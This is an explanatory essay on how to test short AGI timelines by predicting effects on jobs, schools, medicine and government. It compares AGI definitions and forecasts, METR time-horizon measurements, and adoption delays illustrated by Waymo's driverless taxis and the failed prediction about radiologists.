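# Predicting daily life and society if AGI arrives within five to ten years

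## What short-timeline claims say and how predictions about society can test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions differ, sometimes enough to shift the arrival date by years, so forecasters have to state which one they mean. "Short timelines" is the view that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, which from December 2026 means by a date between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036. People who hold this view usually expect large effects on ordinary life, such as changes in what jobs exist, how children learn, where people get medical advice, and what governments do. Those effects are easier to observe than AGI itself, and many would show up in statistics already being collected.

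Predictions about AGI include scenarios and forecasts. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, though its authors may not think every part is likely. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has twenty steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 12% chance of coming true. A forecast gives the probability of one outcome by one date.

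A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might say that if AGI exists by the end of 2031, there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2034 most British adults will have received a prescription with no human clinician involved. If 2031 ends without AGI, the forecast is void. To show how much difference AGI makes, the forecaster also has to give the probability of the same outcome without it. An estimate of 65% would mean the forecaster thinks AGI hardly matters to prescriptions, while 5% would mean they think it matters a great deal.

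### Two claims in one sentence

The prediction "AGI by 2031, and society transformed" combines a claim about capability with a claim about consequences. The first is that some AI system, perhaps running only inside the company that built it, can do the work. The second is that employers, schools, hospitals and governments have handed work over to such systems, and people live differently as a result. The probability that both are true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so it cannot be higher than the probability of either claim alone.

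In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate odds for when AGI will arrive and how soon afterwards it will take over jobs. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs (paid work done mainly by thinking, writing, calculating or communicating) and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He puts the chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrives at 25%, and less than ten years after at 50%. If the length of this delay does not depend on when AGI arrives, which is a simplification Alexander does not assert, the chance that AGI arrives by 2034 and does half of those jobs within three years is 0.5 × 0.25, or one in eight. A reader who assumes that AGI will take over those jobs soon after it arrives would put this chance at 50%, which is four times too high.

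In the table, AGI is early if it arrives by the end of 2031, and social change is early if daily life is plainly different by the end of 2036. These two cut-offs give four combinations, and each cell describes what an ordinary person might notice in 2036.

| | Social change early | Social change late |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI early** | Your employer has closed most of its desk jobs or rebuilt them around AI. Software handles your tax, your first medical opinion and much of your child's teaching. Elections turn on who gets the income. | The news is full of scientific results from AI, and experts agree that it could do your job. You still have the job. The school, the surgery and the tax office work much as they did in 2026. |
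| **AGI late** | AI still fails at long or unfamiliar work, but it is cheap and everywhere. Call centres have gone, homework has changed beyond recognition, and skilled people spend their days checking what software produces. | AI is a better version of the assistant you had in 2026. It saves you some time, as spreadsheets and search engines did, and your working week has kept its shape. |

Large social change could come without AGI, because software that fails at long, messy tasks can still take over short, tidy ones, and some occupations consist largely of those. A wave of call-centre redundancies in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that AGI had arrived. AGI could also arrive years before large social change. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, which is early AGI with late social change by the table's dates. Someone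 in that scenario could keep the same job for five years after AGI arrives, so little social change by 2033 would be weak evidence that AGI had not arrived.

Researchers who study AI progress have had to draw a similar distinction. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) wrote that he had become much more inclined to think that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He had become only moderately more inclined to think that progress will then keep accelerating until it yields superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts), because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. Predicting what happens to a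 nurse or a bus driver requires a further inference, and METR's evidence from inside one company bears on it only indirectly.

### Why a date alone is hard to test

If someone predicts in December 2026 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, almost nothing can prove them wrong before then. Better models in 2027 will not help settle the question, because people who expect AGI in 2060 also expect better models in 2027. Even the deadline may not settle it. A forecaster who gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving also gave a 40% chance that it would not, and one outcome cannot show whether 60% was a sensible estimate.

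Forecasters also change their dates. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. He and his colleagues use the term, roughly, for AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 10 November all of its authors thought this was likely to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down. They had a good reason to revise their forecasts, because METR's assessment of Anthropic pointed to an acceleration that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Forecasters should respond to such evidence, but anyone hoping to check the prediction found that its date had moved by about a year in less than three months.

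Short-timeline claims are easier to test when they come with numerical predictions about what should happen before AGI arrives. Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes one such prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she forecast the longest "time horizon" that METR would measure by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had estimated one new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked there, judged her forecast much too low. Her new guess was over 100 hours. Within two months she had reason to revise her view of AI progress, which a predicted date for AGI alone would not have given her so soon.

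Once AI models solve nearly every task in a test, the scores no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Predictions about daily life can be checked against employment surveys, school timetables and hospital waiting lists, which don't have this limit and bear directly on the second claim, the one most people care about. But these measures change late. A believer in short timelines can always answer a flat statistic by saying that the change is still coming, and sometimes this will be true. Believers therefore have to write down beforehand how much delay their theory allows.

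### Capability and daily life in December 2026

Much of the case for short timelines relies on the time horizon, a measure that METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled professionals take, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, the researchers pay professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve for each system relating its chance of success to the human time.

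The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, not by how long the AI runs, which is usually several times less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

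In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the comparison is weak evidence about her forecasts. If the trend held and the measure were still meaningful at such lengths, horizons would reach a working year around the autumn of 2028, since a working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27.

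However, a long time horizon on software tasks does not yet amount to AGI, as METR has made clear. Its human testers start each task without prior context, whereas most professionals rely on years of it. Its tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

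Results on less tidy work are weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. That is one small employer's standard, but it is closer to what "AGI" means than a set of coding problems is.

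More than a billion people already use AI, but most of them still go to the same job, send their children to a school with human teachers, and wait to see a human doctor. Headline employment figures also look much as they did before. If machines can do a skilled programmer's work for a day or more at a stretch, we need to explain why so little else has changed.

People who hold short timelines answer that the decisive systems don't exist yet but soon will. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which outsiders can only partly check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress runs away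 from human control or understanding. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) quoted the remark to reject it. Alexander, who gives even odds by 2034, holds a slower version of the same outlook.

Sceptics think people read too much into the measurements. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is arbitrary and leaves out reliability, and that the chart covers software tasks, not general intelligence. Requiring higher reliability lowers the line more than it changes the slope, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. The objection about software is harder to answer, because METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

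In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that companies observe in their own work. He calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work improved as fast as METR's tasks, it would lag them by only a year and a half. The gap is growing, however, which is a stronger challenge to short timelines. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, progress on benchmarks will be a poor guide to when people's jobs change.

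Daily life so far provides little evidence against either short or long timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and slow uptake afterwards would predict that life in December 2026 will look ordinary, and so would someone who expects no AGI for decades. Their predictions must differ at some point, and the practical problem is to identify where and record it before the results are in.

Testing short-timeline claims starts with deciding what counts as AGI, estimating how long its effects take to reach ordinary people, and working out the likely consequences for jobs, home life, schools and government. The next steps are to turn vague predictions into dated questions, choose questions on which short and long timelines imply different answers, and compare what people say with how they bet, invest and plan. The last step is to score the predictions and check how earlier forecasts of this kind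 turned out.

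## Deciding what counts as AGI and when it has arrived

Rewording the question can move an AGI forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 when it was defined as machines that could take over every occupation. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two ought to arrive at about the same time. The academics' answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a milestone's probability by a given year or for the year in which it would reach a given probability.

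Forecasters still misunderstand each other in this way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may be predicting when they discuss "timelines", including the first AI system with some particular ability, the first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Predicting daily life requires a definition that implies something about people outside AI companies.

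### What each definition implies about nurses and schools

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, counts an AI as AGI when it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. This standard is demanding because it counts whole jobs, and an AI that could do 90% of the tasks in every office job might still be unable to do any of those jobs alone. An AI that met the definition could do the work of most accountants, claims handlers and planning officers. In a school it could prepare lessons and mark essays, but the definition doesn't imply that it could keep order in a classroom. The definition excludes the physical work that makes up much of nursing, but it covers nurses' notes, their rotas and much of the advice they give by telephone.

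AI could meet Alexander's definition and still be unable to do one in ten knowledge jobs, so a forecaster cannot infer from it that AI could replace any particular occupation, such as judges. The definition also covers only what AI is able to do. Alexander treats the years before employers use that ability separately, as the diffusion gap.

The AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" milestone is much narrower. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could prefer losing its engineers to losing AI while every one of them was still worth employing, so the milestone does not imply that programmers or nurses lose their jobs. A hospital might get better rota software sooner, but to predict larger changes in hospitals, a forecaster has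 to argue that automated coding speeds up AI research, that faster research produces AI good at medicine, and that hospitals then use it. Any of these steps could fail or take years.

One of the project's later milestones, the superhuman AI researcher, is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, but it still concerns a single industry. The milestone after it, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses TED-AI as its definition of "AGI" when it charts its forecasts. This is stricter than Alexander's definition, since most people in knowledge jobs are not top experts. If TED-AI existed, machines could do virtually all the intellectual parts of nursing and teaching, and the reasons to keep a human would be physical work, legal responsibility, or the preferences of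 patients and parents.

Alexander has a similar milestone, AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 50% chance that it arrives within four years of AGI as he defines it, and a 25% chance that it takes more than ten. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean this stronger system could therefore agree with all of Alexander's forecasts and still give a date several years later.

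The best-known public question on the subject is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Matthew Barnett opened on that forecasting site in August 2020. Its criteria are tests that one unified system has to pass:

- It must get through a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to unmask it as a machine.
- Given instructions and suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
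- On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These criteria are easier to check than Alexander's, but we can infer less from a system meeting them. This is the only one of these definitions that requires dexterity, because the system must assemble a model car. Dexterity matters for nursing, but a machine that can follow a kit's instructions may be no use at turning a patient in bed. The criteria also don't require a month of sustained work. A school could learn that the question had resolved without knowing whether the winning system could teach a class. It could infer even less from the resolution of Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI, whose tests include a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

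### Present dates and how they have moved

Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it answers physics questions harder than anything most office jobs involve, but that it is held back because it gets confused, lacks initiative, misjudges its situation and makes things up. He thinks these faults are shrinking about as fast as time horizons are growing. His reasons for a later date include a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and the possibility that AI needs a kind of lasting memory that written notes can't replace.

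The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Without changing the definition of an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo had also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought one would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

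By August they had come to distrust that yardstick. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

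months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. That makes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, and nobody knows that figure well. Anthropic employees surveyed in April put it at about 4 on average, which would move the date to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would move it to spring 2030.

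At the start of 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. For the superhuman AI researcher, several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their fuller model, restricted to runs that matched METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods start from measurements of one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The project also says it could not reach strong conclusions about why its earlier model had been wrong.

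Nikola Jurkovic (2026) made a similar revision in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, and he too relies mainly on METR's assessment. He defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median for its arrival is now around the end of 2027. His median for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development, so he expects only a few months between the two, while Alexander allows years.

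Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. The Metaculus estimate is 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and the question remains open. The estimate was almost the same in early 2025, with a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026, but AGI did not arrive by then. By October 2025 the estimate had slipped to October 2033, and it has since returned to 2030.

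| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028, without slowdown interventions |
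| Metaculus | One system that passes all four tests | 15 April 2030 |

Some of these figures are medians, which can differ from the most likely year. Alexander's most likely year, 2031, is earlier than his median because his forecast has a long tail of late dates. Many readers thought *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

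### The case against AGI by 2030

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but grew less comfortable with what people were inferring from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because they think AI companies will struggle to collect the data AI needs to learn other fields, a problem METR did not study. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. He calls the bottleneck outside AI research plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to argue for it, so he identifies a gap in the case for superintelligence in 2027 more than he supports a later date such as 2040.

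The researcher Ege Erdil gives later dates than Kokotajlo. In a debate between the two, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put about a 20% chance on AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He still expects progress to continue, and predicts that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with robot hands at roughly human speed. A laundry-folding robot in 2027 would therefore be consistent with his later dates for AGI.

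If Tadepalli's bottleneck exists, AI research should keep speeding up while AI's competence in law, medicine and management lags well behind. This is plausible given the evidence so far, and I don't think METR's measurements justify confidence in AGI by 2030. But Erdil's estimate of 20% is still far too large a chance to dismiss.

### As fast as is technically feasible

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming no such slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then made all their forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown was.

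Forecasting AGI on the assumption that nobody slows it down is reasonable for people studying the technology, but the resulting dates are too early for anyone who wants to know what will actually happen. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2031 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. Metaculus forecasters list a collapse in AI funding and a war over Taiwan among the factors that could shift their date. Their question has no condition attached, so their forecast should already account for these risks as well as new laws. Around the start of 2025, Jurkovic expected AGI in 2027 but put his median for superintelligence at mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war.

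Forecasters can also use the condition as an excuse. Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project are both campaigning for a pause or a slower pace. If they succeed, the absence of AGI in 2028 should not count against their forecasts. If they win only a modest safety law or a few months' delay at one company, they and their critics will disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial". A forecaster who uses this condition should say in advance what would trigger it, such as a legal limit on training that binds the leading companies for at least six months.

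Conditional forecasts partly avoid the problem because they apply only if AGI arrives, so a slowdown that prevents it doesn't make them wrong. But if AGI has arrived by 2031, governments have probably done little to stop it, and forecasts of that world's laws and elections should account for this bias.

### Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

AI's abilities are so uneven that two honest observers could look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's, so the same model's horizon varies roughly 40- to 60-fold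 within software alone.

Outside software, the measurements are cruder. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Observers could declare that AGI is already here or deny it for decades, depending on whether they judge AI by its best or worst abilities. A definition therefore needs to specify what share of work the AI must be able to do and how well.

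Definitions also differ on whether unreleased models count. Alexander counts from when the AI exists and treats the time taken to release it as part of the diffusion gap, while the Metaculus question requires a public announcement. A company could therefore have AGI by Alexander's definition months before it met the Metaculus one, and outsiders might not know. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that independent testers can examine a company from the inside, but only under conditions the company sets.

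People also change definitions after the event, sometimes without noticing. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, by early 2027, which is now only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the phrase well in advance so that the prediction could be tested, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Without that work, Anthropic and its critics could declare success or failure in 2027 by choosing whichever model results suited them. Sceptics can also change the definition by requiring that AGI learn from as few examples as a person does. That requirement is legitimate in 2026, but if someone first proposes it in 2031, in response to a system that does most office jobs, it will look like a way to avoid admitting that AGI has arrived.

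### A model condition

The condition below counts whole jobs, as Alexander does, because they link AGI to daily life. Testing every job is impractical, so the condition uses a random sample of 30, which the forecaster draws now so that nobody can choose convenient jobs later. An AI that could do exactly 90% of knowledge jobs would have about a 65% chance of passing at least 27 of the 30, and one that could do 70% would have about a 1% chance. Unreleased systems count only after independent people have tried them, so a company can delay the verdict by refusing access. The condition makes no exception for slowdowns, so a forecaster's probability has to account for laws and wars that might cause them.

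> AGI has arrived if, by 31 December 2031, one AI system has shown that it can do at least 27 of 30 knowledge-work occupations for a month each. It must do them as well as a typical experienced employee, with no human doing any part of the work. The system need not have been released. The forecaster draws the 30 at random from the United States government's list of occupations and publishes them by 31 January 2027. A panel of five decides by majority vote by 30 June 2032, using only trials that the panel or independent testers have run. People who expect AGI by the deadline choose two members, people who don't expect it choose two more, and all four must accept the chair.

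## Estimating the delay between an AI capability and its effects on ordinary life

A panel could rule in 2032 that AGI had arrived while most people's jobs, schools and doctors were still much as they had been in 2026. To predict when ordinary life will change, a forecaster has to estimate the delay as well as the arrival date, and it helps to divide the delay into steps:

1. **Capability:** an AI system can do the task, at least in a laboratory.
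2. **Product:** a company makes something that does the task reliably enough to sell.
3. **Price:** using it becomes cheaper than whatever people did before.
4. **Permission:** regulators allow it, and insurers will cover the damage if it goes wrong.
5. **Adoption:** people and organisations start to use it.
6. **Reorganisation:** firms and households change their jobs, budgets and routines to suit it.
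7. **Statistics:** the change grows large enough for surveys and official counts to pick it up.

Delays add up when one step has to wait for another, but some steps overlap. For example, a company can negotiate with regulators while it is still improving its product. Progress can also go backwards.

### Driverless taxis

Google started the research project that became Waymo in 2009. About eleven years later, in 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

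Cost is still a problem. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was trying to become more cost-effective (Claims Journal, February 2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the company's filings with a state regulator to show one source of the cost. From July to September, 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California were without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Remote staff also had to help a car about four times per hundred rides.

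Waymo has had to win permission in stages. In July 2026 it could not operate in parts of California or charge for rides in its new vehicle because a state regulator's decision was late, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). The regulator approved the expansion in August. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. This was the second time in 2026 that its freeway rides in California had been halted, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

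The July delay was bureaucratic, but the November ban was a response to a fault in the product. The fault became clear only once thousands of cars were in use, and because of it the company lost a permission it already had. A forecaster who blames regulation for all such delays will overestimate how much a friendlier government could speed things up.

Waymo reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. The figure passed 400,000 across six metropolitan areas by February 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and reached 500,000 by late March. Waymo has published no higher figure since, and in mid-November a spokesperson still put the total at over half a million. The forecasting service FutureSearch estimates between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo now operates in 15 cities and its weekly driverless miles have grown by about half since spring. However, miles are a poor guide to rides. In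 California, miles rose 18% between the second and third quarters while rides fell 3%, although September alone was a record month.

At the end of 2025, Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo, 2025). It will almost certainly miss that target, perhaps by a third or more, even though no outsider had better information about the service and the forecast covered only one year.

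Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about one for every 700 people in the United States. Few households can have sold a car because of it, and national figures on drivers' jobs would not show its effect. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) relays a report that the company wants to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000. At about 110 rides per car each week, roughly today's rate, that would give 2.2 million rides a week, or one for every 150 people. The effects would appear in Phoenix or San Francisco long before they appeared in national data. Direct counts of rides are also late, since it was late November when Hubbard was analysing California's rides from July.

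Driverless taxis are still only partly adopted six years after the first public service began. AI should spread faster through most knowledge work, because software that handles insurance claims doesn't need a fleet of cars and can't cause road accidents.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for a long delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They divide the process into invention, innovation (turning a method into products), early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title, list a different kind of evidence for each stage: benchmarks for invention, "uplift studies" of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation.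 Good results at one stage are weak evidence about the next. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Factory electrification is a historical example of this delay. At first factory owners gained little, because they replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else as it was. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory around the production line, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. This took around forty years from the opening of the first central power station. The delay was shorter for personal computers. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that about 20 years passed between computers becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using them.

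Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the pattern to continue. One is that AI companies can no longer improve their systems just by training them on the internet, so AI has to learn by doing, which can happen only as fast as people adopt it. Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits this. Another is that AI tends to speed up work that wasn't causing the delay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe that earlier technologies have already made the easy parts of many jobs efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In law, both sides of a dispute can use AI to produce more documents, and the client may be no better off.

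A smarter AI system does not remove obstacles that lie outside it, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in capability and still expect slow effects. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it gets better at AI research and uses the gain to improve itself again. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed makes that judgement look less secure, but it is not evidence about obstacles outside AI, such as those in air traffic control.

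The prediction that AI's effects will take decades is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that 2027 will look much like 2025, which people can check. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think political and institutional choices will decide what happens. That may be wise, but it leaves no predictions to score for most of the period in which they disagree with people who hold short timelines. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, they might not resemble those of earlier technologies, so evidence of slow adoption cannot show that the eventual change will be modest.

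### How quickly people are taking up AI

Whether AI is spreading unusually fast depends on whether one counts how many people use it or how much they use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Alexander adds that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage.

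Although 40% of adults used AI, they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours, according to Narayanan. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker, including those who never use it. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, in effect assuming that an hour worked with AI produces about a quarter more. A large number of users also shows less commitment than it would have in the 1980s, because a computer cost a household a lot of money then, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

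People with access to an advanced feature often ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that releasing a technology is different from people adopting it. But they report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore remove some barriers to adoption by changing a default setting, which the makers of electric motors could not do.

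Professional caution is harder to remove. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey were using AI, but that included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share using a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are two years old and models have improved greatly since, so a forecaster needs a newer survey for a baseline.

For 2026, the evidence on outcomes is better than the evidence on use. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger judges the average effect so far to be very small, with large parts of the economy completely untouched. Even software developers, whose work has changed most, made up a larger share of American employment than a year earlier. Berger expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, through a long series of separate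 transitions, some of them rapid. A single estimate of the delay could therefore be misleading. For example, a translator could lose most of their work within two years while a probation officer noticed no change for fifteen.

### What went wrong with the radiologist prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he thought deep learning would obviously outperform these doctors, who interpret medical scans, within five years. He has since withdrawn the prediction. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. One successful hospital is a poor sample of a national workforce, since it may have attracted more patients, but Narayanan also cites projections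 that the profession will grow for decades.

Hinton made one prediction about capability and drew from it a conclusion about employment. To get from the first to the second, he needed several further assumptions. One was that hospitals would let software interpret scans without a doctor taking responsibility, despite malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. Another was that reading scans is more or less the whole job, although radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. The third was that the number of scans would stay roughly the same, and arithmetic shows how much depends on it:

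radiologists needed = number of scans × radiologist hours per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works

If AI cuts the time per scan by 30%, a hospital doing the same number of scans needs 30% fewer radiologists. If it instead does 2.2 times as many scans, it needs about 55% more radiologists, which would match the growth at the Mayo Clinic. The time saving and the increase in scans are invented figures. They show that a useful tool and a growing profession are compatible, not that AI caused the extra hiring.

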